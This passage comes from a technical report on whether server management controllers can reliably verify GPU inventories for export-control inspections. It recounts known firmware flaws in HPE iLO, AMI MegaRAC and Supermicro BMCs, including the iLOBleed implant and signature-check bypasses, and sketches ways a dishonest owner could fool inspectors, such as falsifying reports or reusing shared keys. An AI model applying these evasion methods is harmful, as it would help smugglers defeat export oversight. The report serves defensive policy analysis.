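In a fleet of 12,500 servers, that is about 4,200. After three years, the share would be 71%. An inspector could not treat every mismatch as suspicious, and a smuggler could explain missing GPUs as repairs.

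NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that customers can create their own signed baseline for checking devices in the field. This suits a company that wants to keep track of its own machines, but in an export control scheme it would let the company under inspection write the baseline that inspectors use. The manufacturer or an approved repairer would have to sign the new baseline instead, and someone would have to account for any GPUs removed. Replacing a motherboard would cause more trouble than replacing a GPU, because the BMC's key is removed with the old board.

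### The buyer these tools assume

HPE and Dell both sell these checks as protection for the buyer. HPE says platform certificates help detect tampering in the supply chain. Dell's data sheet for the PC version of SCV lists "Product tampering between order and delivery" as the problem SCV solves. In its review, NCC Group considered an attacker who temporarily has the server during transport, and left out attacks on the factory.

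Government testing took a similar approach. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues set up PCVT for an HPE ProLiant DL360 and SCV for a Dell PowerEdge R650 in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), so an organisation could check the servers before accepting them. NIST's wider project also covers checks while a machine is in use, but the organisation is still checking its own equipment.

An honest buyer wants to detect any tampering, so NCC Group recommends wiping the boot drive and starting the server from a trusted operating system. The buyer also downloads the checking program directly from Dell. These precautions make it hard for someone who intercepted the server to falsify the result.

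The same precautions don't help if the buyer is the suspect, because the buyer controls the operating system, the program and the report. A dishonest buyer could change "mismatch" to "match" before sending the report to an inspector, without breaking any cryptography.

An inspector could avoid some of this by running SCV from a separate computer, which Dell supports for anyone with an iDRAC login. The server would have to be on, because otherwise iDRAC would leave an HGX H100 board out of the inventory. The inspector would still depend on iDRAC for the list of parts. NCC Group notes that the inventory has no challenge-response protocol of its own, so iDRAC's proof that it has the right key does not show that the list is current or correct. An owner who could interfere with iDRAC's inventory, or with its connection to the inspector, might be able to supply an old list.

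SCV could still expose non-working replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case, because a replica has no iDRAC key and so cannot answer the challenge. But the inspector would have to connect directly to the machine, so that nobody could relay the challenge to a genuine server elsewhere.

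## HPE iLO: a firmware implant and a readable factory record

An inventory that comes through the BMC is only as reliable as the BMC's firmware. HPE's iLO is a useful test case because researchers have reverse-engineered two generations of it and attackers have hidden working malware in one of them. HPE built iLO 4 into its Gen8 and Gen9 servers, iLO 5 into Gen10 (from mid-2017), iLO 6 into Gen11 and iLO 7 into Gen12. Most of the worst findings concern iLO 4, which is probably too old to be common in servers with export-controlled GPUs, but some also apply to later generations.

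### From a login bypass to the host's memory

Moore calls CVE-2017-12542 (a number in the public catalogue of software flaws) the most exploited iLO bug. HPE (2017) rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 because anyone who could reach iLO 4 over the network could exploit it without logging in. iLO 4's web server copied part of each request into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. An overlong request overwrote neighbouring data, which let an attacker bypass the login or run code on the controller. HPE fixed the flaw in version 2.53.

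Fabien Perigaud, who reported the flaw, was one of three researchers who spent more than 200 days studying iLO's internals to find out whether someone who controlled iLO could also get into the running host. An iLO administrator can always restart a server from a different disk, but people notice a restart. *Riding the lightning* (Perigaud, Gazet and Czarny, 2019) describes a less noticeable method. One program in iLO 4 can read and write a range of the host's memory, apparently to collect records of hardware errors. The researchers used this access to insert their own code into an up-to-date Linux system while it was running. Synacktiv's *HP iLO talk at Recon Brx 2018* (2018) includes videos of the attack, from the login bypass to control of the host.

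The NotPetya ransomware leaves its encryption key in the server's memory. The three researchers, working with Adrien Guinet, used the same iLO access to recover the key and start the decryption.

In chip tracking, the owner already controls the host, so attacks from the host on iLO matter more than attacks from iLO on the host. By default, iLO 4 carried out commands from the host without authentication. A program with full rights on the host could create an iLO administrator account, send new firmware, or read a factory record containing the original administrator password.

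HPE's signature should still have kept altered firmware out. iLO 4 checked the signature during an update and again at each start, when the bootloader (the first program to run) checked the core of the operating system, and the core checked the applications. But nothing checked the bootloader itself, so iLO 4 had no root of trust. Anyone who could write to iLO's flash chip could replace the bootloader with one that skipped its check, and then change everything that loaded after it.

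A second flaw, CVE-2018-7078, gave attackers access to the flash chip. iLO's update program was supposed to reject malformed firmware files, but it copied lines of text from them without checking their length, so an attacker could use such a file to take over the program. An attacker on the host needed no iLO login and could do this even if an administrator had disabled iLO. HPE fixed the flaw in mid-2018, in version 2.60 of iLO 4 and version 1.30 of iLO 5.

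Those fixes help an owner keep intruders out, but an owner who wants to install altered firmware can leave the old version in place. A tracking scheme would therefore have to set a minimum firmware version and confirm it without relying on iLO's own report.

### iLOBleed and the upgrade that never happened

In December 2021, the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz described malware it named iLOBleed, which did what the researchers had shown to be possible. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had been investigating incidents since 2020, and the victims were Iranian organisations.

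The attackers disguised iLOBleed as a module of the iLO 4 firmware. It was in the controller's flash memory, so reinstalling the host's operating system did not remove it. Updating the iLO firmware should have removed it, but iLOBleed silently blocked the update and made it appear to succeed. According to researchers quoted by SecurityWeek, it produced the expected messages and logs and showed the new version number in the web console and elsewhere.

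HPE had redesigned iLO's login page between versions, so a person who knew both designs could spot an infected controller. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a screenshot in which an infected controller displays version 2.55 on the page design of version 2.30. Inventory software that collected only the version number would have recorded the controller as up to date.

The attackers used this access to destroy data. They set iLOBleed to wipe the server's disks at intervals, so a victim who reinstalled everything could lose it all again. Amnpardaz thought this was a blunder, because wiping disks draws attention to malware that must have been expensive to develop. Someone using such an implant to evade chip tracking would have no reason to wipe the disks, and could leave the server working normally for years.

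The Record reported that nobody had identified the attackers or established how they first got in. They might have exploited old iLO firmware over the network or reached iLO from a host they had already infected. HPE (2022) linked the implant to CVE-2017-12542, told customers to install the 2017 update, and said iLO 2, 3 and 5 were not affected.

In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, a poster from Amnpardaz disagreed that updating was enough. The poster said an infected controller would appear to install the update without doing so, and an attacker could put an older, vulnerable version back on a clean one because HPE's servers allowed downgrades. The poster had also seen attacks on fully patched servers up to Gen10, though the persistent implant had turned up only in iLO 4. According to the poster, there was no trusted way at the time to check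 a server's iLO firmware directly. Amnpardaz released a free scanner for this later that month.

Many old controllers were still in use. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, found 7,799 iLO controllers on the public internet. Of these, 5,126 were iLO 4 and 2,322 were iLO 3, so only about 350 could have had HPE's newer protection.

### The silicon root of trust in iLO 5

HPE designed iLO 5 to reject altered firmware at every start. Permanent start-up code in the chip checks the first bootloader before running it. Further checks cover a second bootloader, the operating system kernel and finally the applications. HPE calls this the silicon root of trust, and it closes the gap in iLO 4.

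Perigaud and his colleagues found a mistake in the last link of this chain. Before loading the applications, the operating system's kernel looks up the HPE key needed to check their signature. If the kernel could not find a key, it could report success instead of failure. The researchers used the earlier update flaw to install altered applications on an iLO 5, and used this mistake to run them. They reported the mistake, CVE-2018-7113, in September 2018, and HPE fixed it in version 1.37 the following month.

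Even after the correction, the faulty core from earlier versions still has a valid HPE signature, which the iLO 5 chip cannot revoke. In December 2018, HPE added a setting that makes iLO 5 refuse older firmware. Once it is on, an administrator cannot switch it off. According to the Amnpardaz poster, the setting was off by default. It applies only to the update program, so it does not stop someone who writes to the flash chip directly.

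Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny (2021), in *HPE iLO 5 security*, showed that this gap was real. They combined recent firmware with an old, faulty core, altered one of the programs the core loads, and wrote the result to the flash chip by hand. The server started and ran the altered code. They concluded that iLO 5's secure start-up was permanently broken, because HPE could not revoke the old firmware parts in hardware.

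Doing this requires opening the case, which an owner can do but a remote intruder cannot. On some models, an owner may be able to do it without opening the case. Gazet and colleagues tried to install version 1.20, which predates the fixes for both 2018 flaws, through iLO's normal web page. A ProLiant ML110 Gen10 accepted it, but a newer MicroServer Gen10 Plus rejected everything they tried below version 1.40. They reported the difference to HPE. Two models are too few to show how other Gen10 servers behave, and neither is an AI server.

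The same work raises doubts about how iLO 5 keeps secrets. HPE had begun to encrypt its firmware, using keys that iLO derives from values stored in its chip. The researchers used a flaw that Nicolas Iooss had reported in 2018 to read the values for the outer layer. They also found that iLO 5 encrypts users' passwords but stores the key in a second file, so code running on the controller can read both files and recover the passwords. If iLO 5 stored its identity key in a similar way, altered firmware could copy it.

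### The factory record in iLO 4

In August 2026, Moore returned to the factory record that Perigaud and colleagues had read from the host. The record is a small block of data that the factory writes to each iLO 4. It includes the server's serial number, the administrator's user name and the original password, which HPE also prints on a tag attached to the server.

Moore read the record over the network without logging in. Moore used a separate memory flaw in iLO 4's SSH server, which handles remote text logins, to reach the internal service that returns the record. The service checks that the requested data lies within the record's limits, but not who sent the request. Moore confirmed the result by matching the serial number to the server and logging in as administrator with the recovered password.

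Moore shows firmware version 2.30, which is much older than 2.82, the last version HPE released for iLO 4. The slides do not establish that the network route works on every version in between. Access from the host requires full rights on the host, which an owner already has.

Moore also used scans of the public internet and an anonymised sample of company networks to estimate how many iLO controllers still use their factory password. In this data, 14,579 controllers gave out a hash of the administrator's password, a scrambled form that lets a computer test guesses without trying to log in.

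| Generation | Controllers that gave out an administrator hash | Found on the factory password | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLO 4 | 7,816 | 669 | 8.56% |
| iLO 5 | 4,185 | 1 | 0.02% |
| iLO 6 | 2,342 | 0 | 0% |
| Older or unidentified | 236 | 24 | 10.2% |

The 694 controllers belonged to 84 organisations, and only six were on the public internet. Moore found them by guessing passwords and did not read their factory records, so the evidence that their passwords are factory passwords is indirect, but it is fairly strong. Eight-digit passwords made up 17.2% of the iLO passwords that Moore cracked, compared with 0.22% for other makers, and almost every value appeared on just one machine.

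The true counts could be much higher than the table shows for every generation, because Moore's only complete search covered passwords made of eight digits, of which there are 10⁸, or 100 million. HPE also uses eight-character passwords drawn from 34 letters and digits, which gives 34⁸, or about 1.8 trillion, possibilities. Moore did not search all of those, and attributes the low counts for newer generations to the incomplete search. The table therefore does not show that owners of iLO 5 and iLO 6 nearly always change the password.

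Updating the firmware does not replace the password either. Of the 694 controllers, 269 were running version 2.82.

For chip tracking, the password is the less important part of the record, because the owner is entitled to it. But if outsiders can obtain the factory password, a dishonest owner can blame an intruder when an inspector finds altered firmware, and the inspector may struggle to prove otherwise.

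### What a version or serial number proves

iLOBleed displayed a false version number because the implant controlled the program that reported it. Altered firmware could falsify the serial number in the same way, though nobody has reported that iLOBleed did.

A genuine serial number is also easy to obtain. The factory record is one source, and Moore's scanner can also read a serial number from an HPE controller without logging in. Someone building a replica server could collect serial numbers from real machines and have the replica report them.

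Moore found that iLO 4 and iLO 5 firmware lists a command for permanently rewriting the identity data of the host's memory modules, and assigns it to the lowest privilege level that an ordinary account receives. Moore cautions that the controller may enforce a different level from the one listed in the firmware.

HPE's factory identity certificate would expose the replica, but not an implant inside a genuine controller. If the firmware can use the identity key, so can the implant. NVIDIA's eRoT, which fingerprints the BMC's flash from outside, should detect an implant like iLOBleed, because the implant's code has to be in flash to survive a restart.

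### iLO 5, iLO 6 and iLO 7

Researchers have demonstrated the 2017 login bypass, the route into host memory and the network route to the factory record only on iLO 4, and iLOBleed has been found only there. For iLO 5, the main lasting concern is old signed firmware. Gazet and colleagues also found flaws in iLO 5 that let a program on the host run code on the controller. HPE fixed these flaws in version 2.41 in March 2021. The researchers also said that iLO 5 lacked protections against such attacks that ordinary operating systems had used for about 20 years.

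Less is public about iLO 6. Moore's DEF CON slides list iLO 5 and iLO 6 together among the products with new results. They also list forced firmware downgrades as one technique, but do not link it to a generation. *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026), from Moore's company, runZero, names HPE iLO as affected but does not specify which generations. runZero is withholding technical details until the manufacturers have had time to respond.

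Moore's lists stop at iLO 6. iLO 7 uses a newer chip, which HPE says contains a Secure Enclave, a separate, tamper-resistant security system. HPE designed the enclave to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for hardware that protects keys, and says that iLO's firmware can reach the secrets inside only through a small set of private commands. If the identity key is in the enclave, extracting it should be much harder than reading a file on iLO 5, but altered firmware might still be able to get signatures from the enclave.

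## AMI MegaRAC: flaws in firmware used on AI servers

The BMC in HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server, runs MegaRAC, firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), instead of HPE's iLO. A verifier therefore cannot assume that every HPE server has an iLO or its factory certificate. AMI supplies BMC firmware to many server makers, so one mistake in MegaRAC can appear in competing brands at the same time.

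### Which AI servers run MegaRAC

Server makers can ship AMI's standard firmware unchanged or adapt it, according to *Vulnerabilities in BMC Firmware Affect OT/IoT Device Security* by the security company Nozomi Networks. The company lists Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the makers whose BMC firmware uses or once used MegaRAC. SecurityWeek adds Huawei and Inspur, and reports that millions of devices have AMI's BMC products.

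These lists name companies, but a company can use different firmware in different products, so evidence that a product runs MegaRAC has to be about that specific model. Dell's PowerEdge servers have iDRAC, for example, but a speaker in Eclypsium's podcast episode *BTS #54* (2025) mentions Dell power switches that run MegaRAC.

HPE states in a security notice that the Cray XD670 uses an AMI BMC, and Eclypsium tested MegaRAC on a physical XD670.

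The evidence that NVIDIA's DGX H100 uses MegaRAC is indirect but strong. *Breaking BMC* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023) reported that NVIDIA's security team found flaws in MegaRAC while examining an unnamed NVIDIA product. At about the same time, NVIDIA patched a group of flaws in the DGX H100's BMC. Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, lists 15 of them, including a timing leak, a memory overflow and poorly protected credentials. The team had found all three types of flaw in MegaRAC. Older DGX servers also ran AMI's firmware. SecurityWeek reported that it contained fixed login credentials (CVE-2020-11483, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity).

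Moore lists NVIDIA among the companies that use OpenBMC, so findings about MegaRAC may not apply to the newer DGX B200 or B300.

### What NVIDIA's security team found

Tereshkin and Zabrocki presented the work at the DEF CON security conference on 12 August 2023, and NVIDIA described it in a later blog post. The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered firmware copied from a device. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine of them.

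Attackers could exploit some of these flaws without logging in. MegaRAC compared a submitted username with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first difference, so an attacker could tell from the response time how much of a guess was correct. With a valid username, the attacker could then use a weakness in IPMI itself to get a password hash and test guesses against it offline.

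A more serious flaw was in the login code, which copied text from the user into a fixed amount of memory without checking the text's length. NVIDIA's team used this flaw to run its own code on the BMC without logging in. Perigaud and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in iLO 4.

Ordinary operating systems have several defences that make such mistakes harder to exploit, and the team found that MegaRAC lacked them:

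- Nothing stopped the processor from running data in the stack, a program's temporary storage, as if it were code.
- The programs had no check values in the stack to reveal an overflow.
- Code loaded at predictable addresses, so an attacker knew where to find it.
- Nothing restricted which instructions a hijacked program could jump to.
- Programs did not run in sandboxes, which would have limited what a hijacked program could reach.

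An attacker needed a login to exploit other flaws. MegaRAC encrypted its users' passwords but stored the decryption keys in the same database. A logged-in user could query that database, and the team recovered every username and password from it. Another interface let a logged-in user read and change any amount of memory anywhere in the running IPMI program. The team used it to turn on a hidden download feature, which did not check file paths properly and so let them download protected system files.

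A server's owner can meet the login requirement. If MegaRAC stored an identity key the way it stored passwords, the owner could recover the key and use it on another machine. NVIDIA's account does not mention an identity key in the firmware, and the owner would still be unable to reach a key stored in an eRoT.

### From the BMC to the host

The team then moved from the BMC to the host in two ways. In the first, the team used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the host's start-up options and take control of its operating system without a host password. Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start the host, was off on this machine. NVIDIA notes that the BMC could have turned it off anyway, unless the host's firmware settings had their own password.

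The second route used the BMC's direct write access to the flash chip that holds the host's start-up firmware and settings. The team confirmed in a test that writing to the chip could disable Secure Boot. For their DEF CON talk, Tereshkin and Zabrocki combined about a dozen flaws into one attack, which let an attacker who started with no knowledge of the BMC put malicious firmware in the server's flash.

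An owner who runs the host has little need for either route. The routes matter more in a data centre that rents out whole servers, where the tenant runs the host. Designers of an export-control scheme might prefer tracking software that the tenant controls, since the tenant may have less reason than the operator to hide the GPUs. But the operator controls the BMC and could use it to alter the tenant's software.

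### What AMI and NVIDIA fixed

NVIDIA gave AMI detailed reports of the flaws, and AMI patched them and coordinated fixes with the companies that use its firmware. NVIDIA also published its own CVE entries so that its customers could act sooner. One entry, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25531* (2023), covers poorly protected credentials in the DGX H100's BMC. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, and NVIDIA fixed it in firmware version 23.08.18.

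The public entries don't show whether the 15 flaws patched in the DGX H100 are all among the team's 18. NVIDIA doesn't report that AMI added the missing memory defences, and it advises buyers to demand them from their suppliers.

Other makers may have applied only some of the fixes. Vlad Babkin, a researcher at Eclypsium, said they may have skipped flaws whose descriptions made them sound minor. According to Babkin, one flaw is described as a way to read a password from the BMC, but a determined attacker could also use it to run commands.

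### CVE-2024-54085: a login check that trusted the client

The best-known MegaRAC flaw is in Redfish. MegaRAC can offer Redfish to the host over an internal link and can accept the host's requests on that link without a password. The BMC therefore has to distinguish these requests from those that arrive over the network.

MegaRAC made this decision by reading a header, a line of text sent with a web request. The BMC's front-end web server normally adds this header, but a client could include its own, and the Redfish program did not check whether the value came from the server or the client. An attacker on the network could therefore pose as the host and skip the login.

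Eclypsium had disclosed a very similar flaw, CVE-2023-34329, in July 2023. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) warned in *Critical Vulnerabilities in AMI MegaRAC Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2023) that an attacker could combine it with a second flaw to gain full rights without logging in. AMI's 2023 patch closed the original hole, according to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. Eclypsium found the new flaw when it returned to its earlier work, but could not yet tell whether an incomplete fix or a change elsewhere in the firmware had caused it.

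Eclypsium disclosed the flaw on 11 March 2025, and AMI gave it the maximum severity of 10. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a physical Cray XD670 running two firmware versions, and in an emulator running the latest version. It tested an Asus server only in an emulator, and an ASRockRack device only by analysing its code. HPE and Lenovo published notices for their customers. Eclypsium listed no NVIDIA server among the confirmed cases.

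On the XD670, Eclypsium used the flaw to create an administrator account. Such an account does not directly let an attacker run code on the BMC's operating system, but Babkin pointed out that an attacker could do so by also exploiting one of the IPMI flaws from NVIDIA's study, if the server's maker had not fixed it.

This flaw is almost no use to a server's owner, who is already an administrator, but it is very useful to a tenant. Eclypsium notes that an attacker can also exploit it from the host, over the internal link, so a tenant with full rights on a rented server could take over the owner's BMC. An honest operator might then pass false data to an inspector without knowing it.

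Wes Dobry, another speaker on Eclypsium's podcast, said that exploiting the flaw on a thousand BMCs takes the same effort as exploiting it on one, if the attacker can reach them all. A workstation that manages one BMC in a data centre can often reach the rest.

### What is known about the attacks

On 25 June 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation". Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix the flaw or stop using the product, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

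Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes this as the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, and Moore agrees. Attackers had already used another BMC flaw, though. HPE had linked iLOBleed to the iLO 4 login bypass more than three years earlier.

CISA named no attackers or victims and did not describe what happened. In March, Eclypsium had known of no attacks. A week after the listing, Paul Asadoorian, who hosts Eclypsium's podcast, said there was no definitive evidence pointing to any group or country. He named three possible groups, including Volt Typhoon, but had got the names by asking an AI language model who was likely to be responsible.

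Asadoorian also wanted to see the incident data to learn what the attackers did after getting past the login. Without that data, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attackers reached any AI servers, installed altered firmware or took keys.

Estimates of how many machines were at risk are also rough. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) counted 4,110 devices on the public internet that seemed to run MegaRAC, based on TLS certificates apparently issued by AMI. Eclypsium had found roughly 1,000 in March with a different search tool. Neither count shows how many devices had the flaw, and both leave out BMCs on private networks, where careful operators would keep them.

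### Why a version number does not settle whether a server is patched

AMI fixed the flaw in MegaRAC versions 12.7 and 13.5, but a tracking scheme could not simply require those versions, because server makers modify the firmware and use their own version numbers, sometimes a different series for each model. Nozomi Networks found that the BMC's web page does not clearly show which AMI version the firmware is based on.

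Babkin said the only precise way to tell whether a server has the flaw is to try to exploit it. An inspector is unlikely to get permission to do that to every BMC in a working data centre. Babkin also expected that some older servers would never get a fix.

Signed fingerprints from a part outside the BMC, such as an eRoT, would avoid the problem if each maker published the fingerprints of its corrected firmware for every model.

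### Private keys inside public firmware

Server makers put firmware files on their websites so that customers can install updates. If a file contains a private key, anyone who downloads and unpacks it can get the key without access to a server that runs the firmware.

Moore's 2026 research lists such a key in AMI's firmware. It belongs to a certificate authority, an organisation or program that signs other parties' certificates. MegaRAC uses the authority for mutual TLS, a form of TLS in which the client and server prove their identities to each other. Anyone who has the authority's private key can issue certificates in its name, and a BMC that trusts the authority would accept them. Moore calls this a known vulnerability but does not report how many BMCs rely on the authority for logins.

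In 2023, Nozomi Networks had found a fixed key in MegaRAC (CVE-2023-34338) for a TLS certificate built into the firmware. AMI fixed this in a later release, and Nozomi Networks told owners without the update to generate a new certificate on the BMC. That advice suggests that the key identified the BMC to clients connecting to it, and was therefore different from the certificate authority's key.

Nozomi Networks also found flaws in the check meant to make the BMC reject altered configuration backups. The secrets for the check were the same in every copy of the firmware, and the BMC compared only a small part of the result. A logged-in user could therefore get an altered backup accepted and gain full control of the BMC's operating system. An owner with an ordinary administrator account could use this to reach the files where firmware might keep an identity key. AMI's releases up to the third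 quarter of 2021 had these problems, and in 2023 Nozomi Networks still found them in the latest firmware for some devices.

Moore's scan shows that shared keys are common, with 13,669 devices using a TLS key that could be extracted from published firmware. Moore does not break the figure down by maker, so the number of AMI devices is unknown. The certificate authority's key is a separate finding, and 13,669 is not a count of the BMCs that trust it.

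Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes. Rapid7 (2013) reported fixed private keys in Supermicro's firmware. At the time, more than 35,000 Supermicro BMCs were on the public internet. Moore also found the same client key for initial set-up in every Dell generation from iDRAC7 to iDRAC10, but rated the risk as low. That key is separate from the unique key Dell uses for SCV.

| Finding | Whose firmware | What the key is for | What someone with the key could do |
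|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority key (Moore) | AMI | Signing certificates for mutual TLS in Redfish | Issue certificates that a BMC trusting the authority would accept |
| CVE-2023-34338 (Nozomi Networks) | AMI | Probably proving the BMC's identity to visitors | Pose as any BMC that still uses the built-in certificate |
| TLS keys on 13,669 devices (Moore) | Not divided by maker | Proving a device's identity to visitors | Pose as any device with the same key |
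| Set-up key (Moore) | Dell | Identifying iDRAC as a client during set-up | Present the same client identity as a genuine iDRAC |

This kind of key identifies a firmware release or product line but cannot identify an individual machine. Moore's scanner uses the fingerprints of 24 such shared keys to help recognise products.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 servers with the same firmware and never replaces the built-in certificate. A registry of their TLS keys would list the same key 1,000 times. The company could send 999 of the servers abroad and use the remaining one to answer for all of them. It could also send all 1,000 abroad and load the key onto a laptop beside the landmark server. The laptop would sign each new nonce correctly and on time.

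Generating a new certificate on each BMC would give every server a different key, but a verifier would have little reason to trust that key. The manufacturer would not have signed the certificate, and the owner could generate as many certificates as the scheme accepts. An inspector would have to visit each server to register its key, and the BMC's firmware could still read the key from storage.

The mistake would be worse if it involved the key a tracking scheme uses to sign device certificates. A registry might detect two machines using the same copied key, but an owner with the signing key could create valid certificates for servers that don't exist. AMI's published key does not allow this for NVIDIA, HPE or Dell identities, because their certificates trace back to those companies' own root keys.

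## Supermicro: firmware signature checks that failed

If a BMC checks signatures badly, its owner can run altered firmware without the manufacturer's signing key. Supermicro, the server maker linked to the 2026 indictment over replica servers, sold more than 100 motherboard models whose BMCs could accept altered firmware as genuine. Some of these motherboards carry eight-GPU NVIDIA HGX systems. Supermicro first patched the flaw in January 2025, but researchers bypassed the patches twice, and a fix that held did not arrive until January 2026.

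### How a Supermicro BMC checks new firmware

An administrator updates the BMC by uploading a firmware file. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), by a researcher at the firmware security company Binarly, describes three steps that the BMC generally takes before installing the file.

1. The BMC reads Supermicro's public key from its own flash memory, where the key is part of the firmware already running. It reads the signature from the new file.
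2. The BMC reads a list, also in the new file, of the regions that the signature covers. It joins those regions end to end and calculates one fingerprint of the result, usually with SHA-512.
3. The BMC uses the public key to check the signature, usually RSA-4096, against the fingerprint. If they match, it installs the file.

The key and the checking code both come from the firmware already installed, so once altered firmware is running, it controls every later update check.

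The design error is in the second step. The BMC calculates

fingerprint = SHA-512(region 1 ‖ region 2 ‖ … ‖ region *n*)

where ‖ means "followed by". The result depends on what the regions contain and on their order, but not on where they are in the file. When the BMC starts, however, it runs whatever is in the usual places.

Suppose a firmware file has three slots, and the BMC always starts the program in slot 1 and then the one in slot 2. Slot 3 is spare.

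| | Genuine file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | Start-up program | Start-up program |
| Slot 2 | Operating system | Altered operating system |
| Slot 3 | Empty | Genuine operating system |
| Slots the file lists for hashing | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| What the BMC hashes | Start-up program, genuine operating system | Start-up program, genuine operating system |
| What the BMC runs | Start-up program, genuine operating system | Start-up program, altered operating system |

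The altered file contains the genuine operating system, which the signature check reads, and a different one, which the controller runs. It therefore produces the same fingerprint as the original file, so Supermicro's signature is valid for both. The attack doesn't require breaking SHA-512 or RSA, or stealing a key.

Supermicro included the list among the signed regions, which should have prevented this, but the BMC never checked that the list it used was the signed one. An attacker could keep the genuine list as content to be hashed and give the BMC a false list to use.

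### Three rounds of patches

Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA, who had also worked on the MegaRAC study, found the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-10237. Supermicro announced a patch in its January 2025 *Vulnerability Disclosure*, which also covers two memory flaws in the checking code. The BMC did not check the size of some fields in the uploaded file, so an attacker could use a malformed file to take over the BMC while it was checking that file.

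Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) explains the signature flaw. The BMC searched the file for the list and used the first one it found, rather than reading it from a fixed place. Binarly ran an altered file for the X12DPG-OA6, a motherboard for GPU servers, in an emulator and confirmed that its own program started. It then scanned its collection of Supermicro firmware and found hundreds of products affected by Tereshkin's three flaws.

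Supermicro's first patch limited where listed regions could be and which of them could count as signed, but the BMC still used the first list it found. According to the conference talk *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), Binarly had by May 2025 written a false list that obeyed both new rules and used it to replace the bootloader. Supermicro catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-7937.

Binarly also examined a newer board, the X13SEM-F, whose BMC uses a different format for the list. Its check ran in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's ordinary operating system. That separation would normally make a check harder to tamper with, but this one had the same design error, so an attacker could get a modified file accepted without tampering with the check. Ivanov changed 512 bytes of the operating system's kernel. The BMC accepted the file, and Ivanov confirmed on a physical board that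 the altered kernel ran. Supermicro patched this flaw, CVE-2025-6198, together with CVE-2025-7937 in September 2025.

*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how both September patches failed within weeks. The patched BMC checked that the list was in its expected place and that some listed region overlapped that place. It did not check that the region covered the whole list or, in the older format, that the region was signed. The patch for the older format also removed the checks that Supermicro had added in January. Binarly got altered firmware past both patches, and Supermicro issued two more catalogue numbers, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007.

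| Flaw | What the BMC failed to check | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | That the regions it hashed were the ones it would run | January 2025 |
| CVE-2025-7937 | That the list it followed was the genuine one | September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-6198 | The same, for the newer list format | September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-12006 | That the list it followed was part of the signed content | January 2026 |
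| CVE-2025-12007 | The same, for the newer list format | January 2026 |

The January 2026 patches tie the list to the signature. On the older format, the BMC checks that the list it follows is the one it hashes, and restricts the position of every other region. On the newer format, it accepts so few positions that nobody can move the important regions. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that the flaws were fixed.

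Supermicro put the extra code for the X13SEM-F's newer check in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment. Ivanov's reservation was that someone who already has full control of that operating system could bypass the check.

### What the root of trust checked at start-up

A BMC with a working root of trust should block altered firmware at start-up, even if that firmware passed the update check. Supermicro advertised this feature for the X13SEM-F, yet Ivanov's altered kernel ran with the feature turned on. The board checked only the bootloader at start-up, not the kernel or anything the kernel loads.

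This chain stopped much earlier than the one in HPE's iLO 5, which extends to the applications. Other Supermicro boards may differ. In firmware for the R12SPD-R, Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) found code in the second bootloader that checks the kernel and the file systems too. A verifier would have to know what the firmware on each board model checks, because the phrase "root of trust" on a specification sheet does not specify this.

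Binarly found the opposite combination on the X12STL-F. That board's running firmware contains the list of regions to hash, so a new firmware file cannot change the list, and the trick behind CVE-2024-10237 does not work. But Supermicro had not enabled the root of trust, even though the BMC's chip supports it. Binarly used a hardware programmer to write untrusted firmware directly to the flash chip, and the BMC ran it.

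The 2026 patches that Ivanov describes all change the update process. Unless Supermicro has also extended the start-up check, an owner of an X13SEM-F could probably still write an altered kernel to the flash chip by hand and run it. This would be much slower than sending a false update to thousands of servers over the network.

A chip like NVIDIA's eRoT should notice either method, because the genuine content would no longer be where the reference fingerprint expects it.

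### Reinstalling older firmware

A firmware patch helps only if the owner cannot reinstall an earlier, unpatched version. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* lists rollback prevention as part of the company's root of trust. But Ivanov found in 2025 that the X13SEM-F let an administrator replace firmware version 01.04.15 with the older 01.02.33.

Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an advisory on CVE-2025-12007, reports that firmware with the September patch still accepted version 01.03.47, in which Ivanov had found CVE-2025-6198. An owner could have shown an inspector a patched BMC and then reinstalled the flawed version later that day.

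On the two boards Ivanov tested, the January 2026 firmware rejects older versions as a side effect of a change in the file's layout. Supermicro moved some regions of the file, and the stricter check does not accept the old positions. The old files still have valid signatures because Supermicro did not replace its signing keys. Matrosov and Pagani warn that downgrading could become possible again. A minimum version number stored in the chip, or a new signing key, would block downgrades more directly.

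### A test key in production firmware

Before the patch sequence began, Binarly had found another weakness in Supermicro's signature checks. In September 2024, it reported that production BMC firmware trusted a key whose certificate describes it as a test key and has "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. Binarly listed 28 affected models, including the X13SEM-F.

The firmware holds several public keys and accepts a signature that matches any one of them. In the R12SPD-R firmware, the test key was one of the keys for checking the second bootloader and the operating system. Supermicro had not signed those parts with the test key, but it had signed the first bootloader with that key in several other firmware files. Binarly inferred that some BMC chips probably have the test key in their permanent memory, where an update could not remove it.

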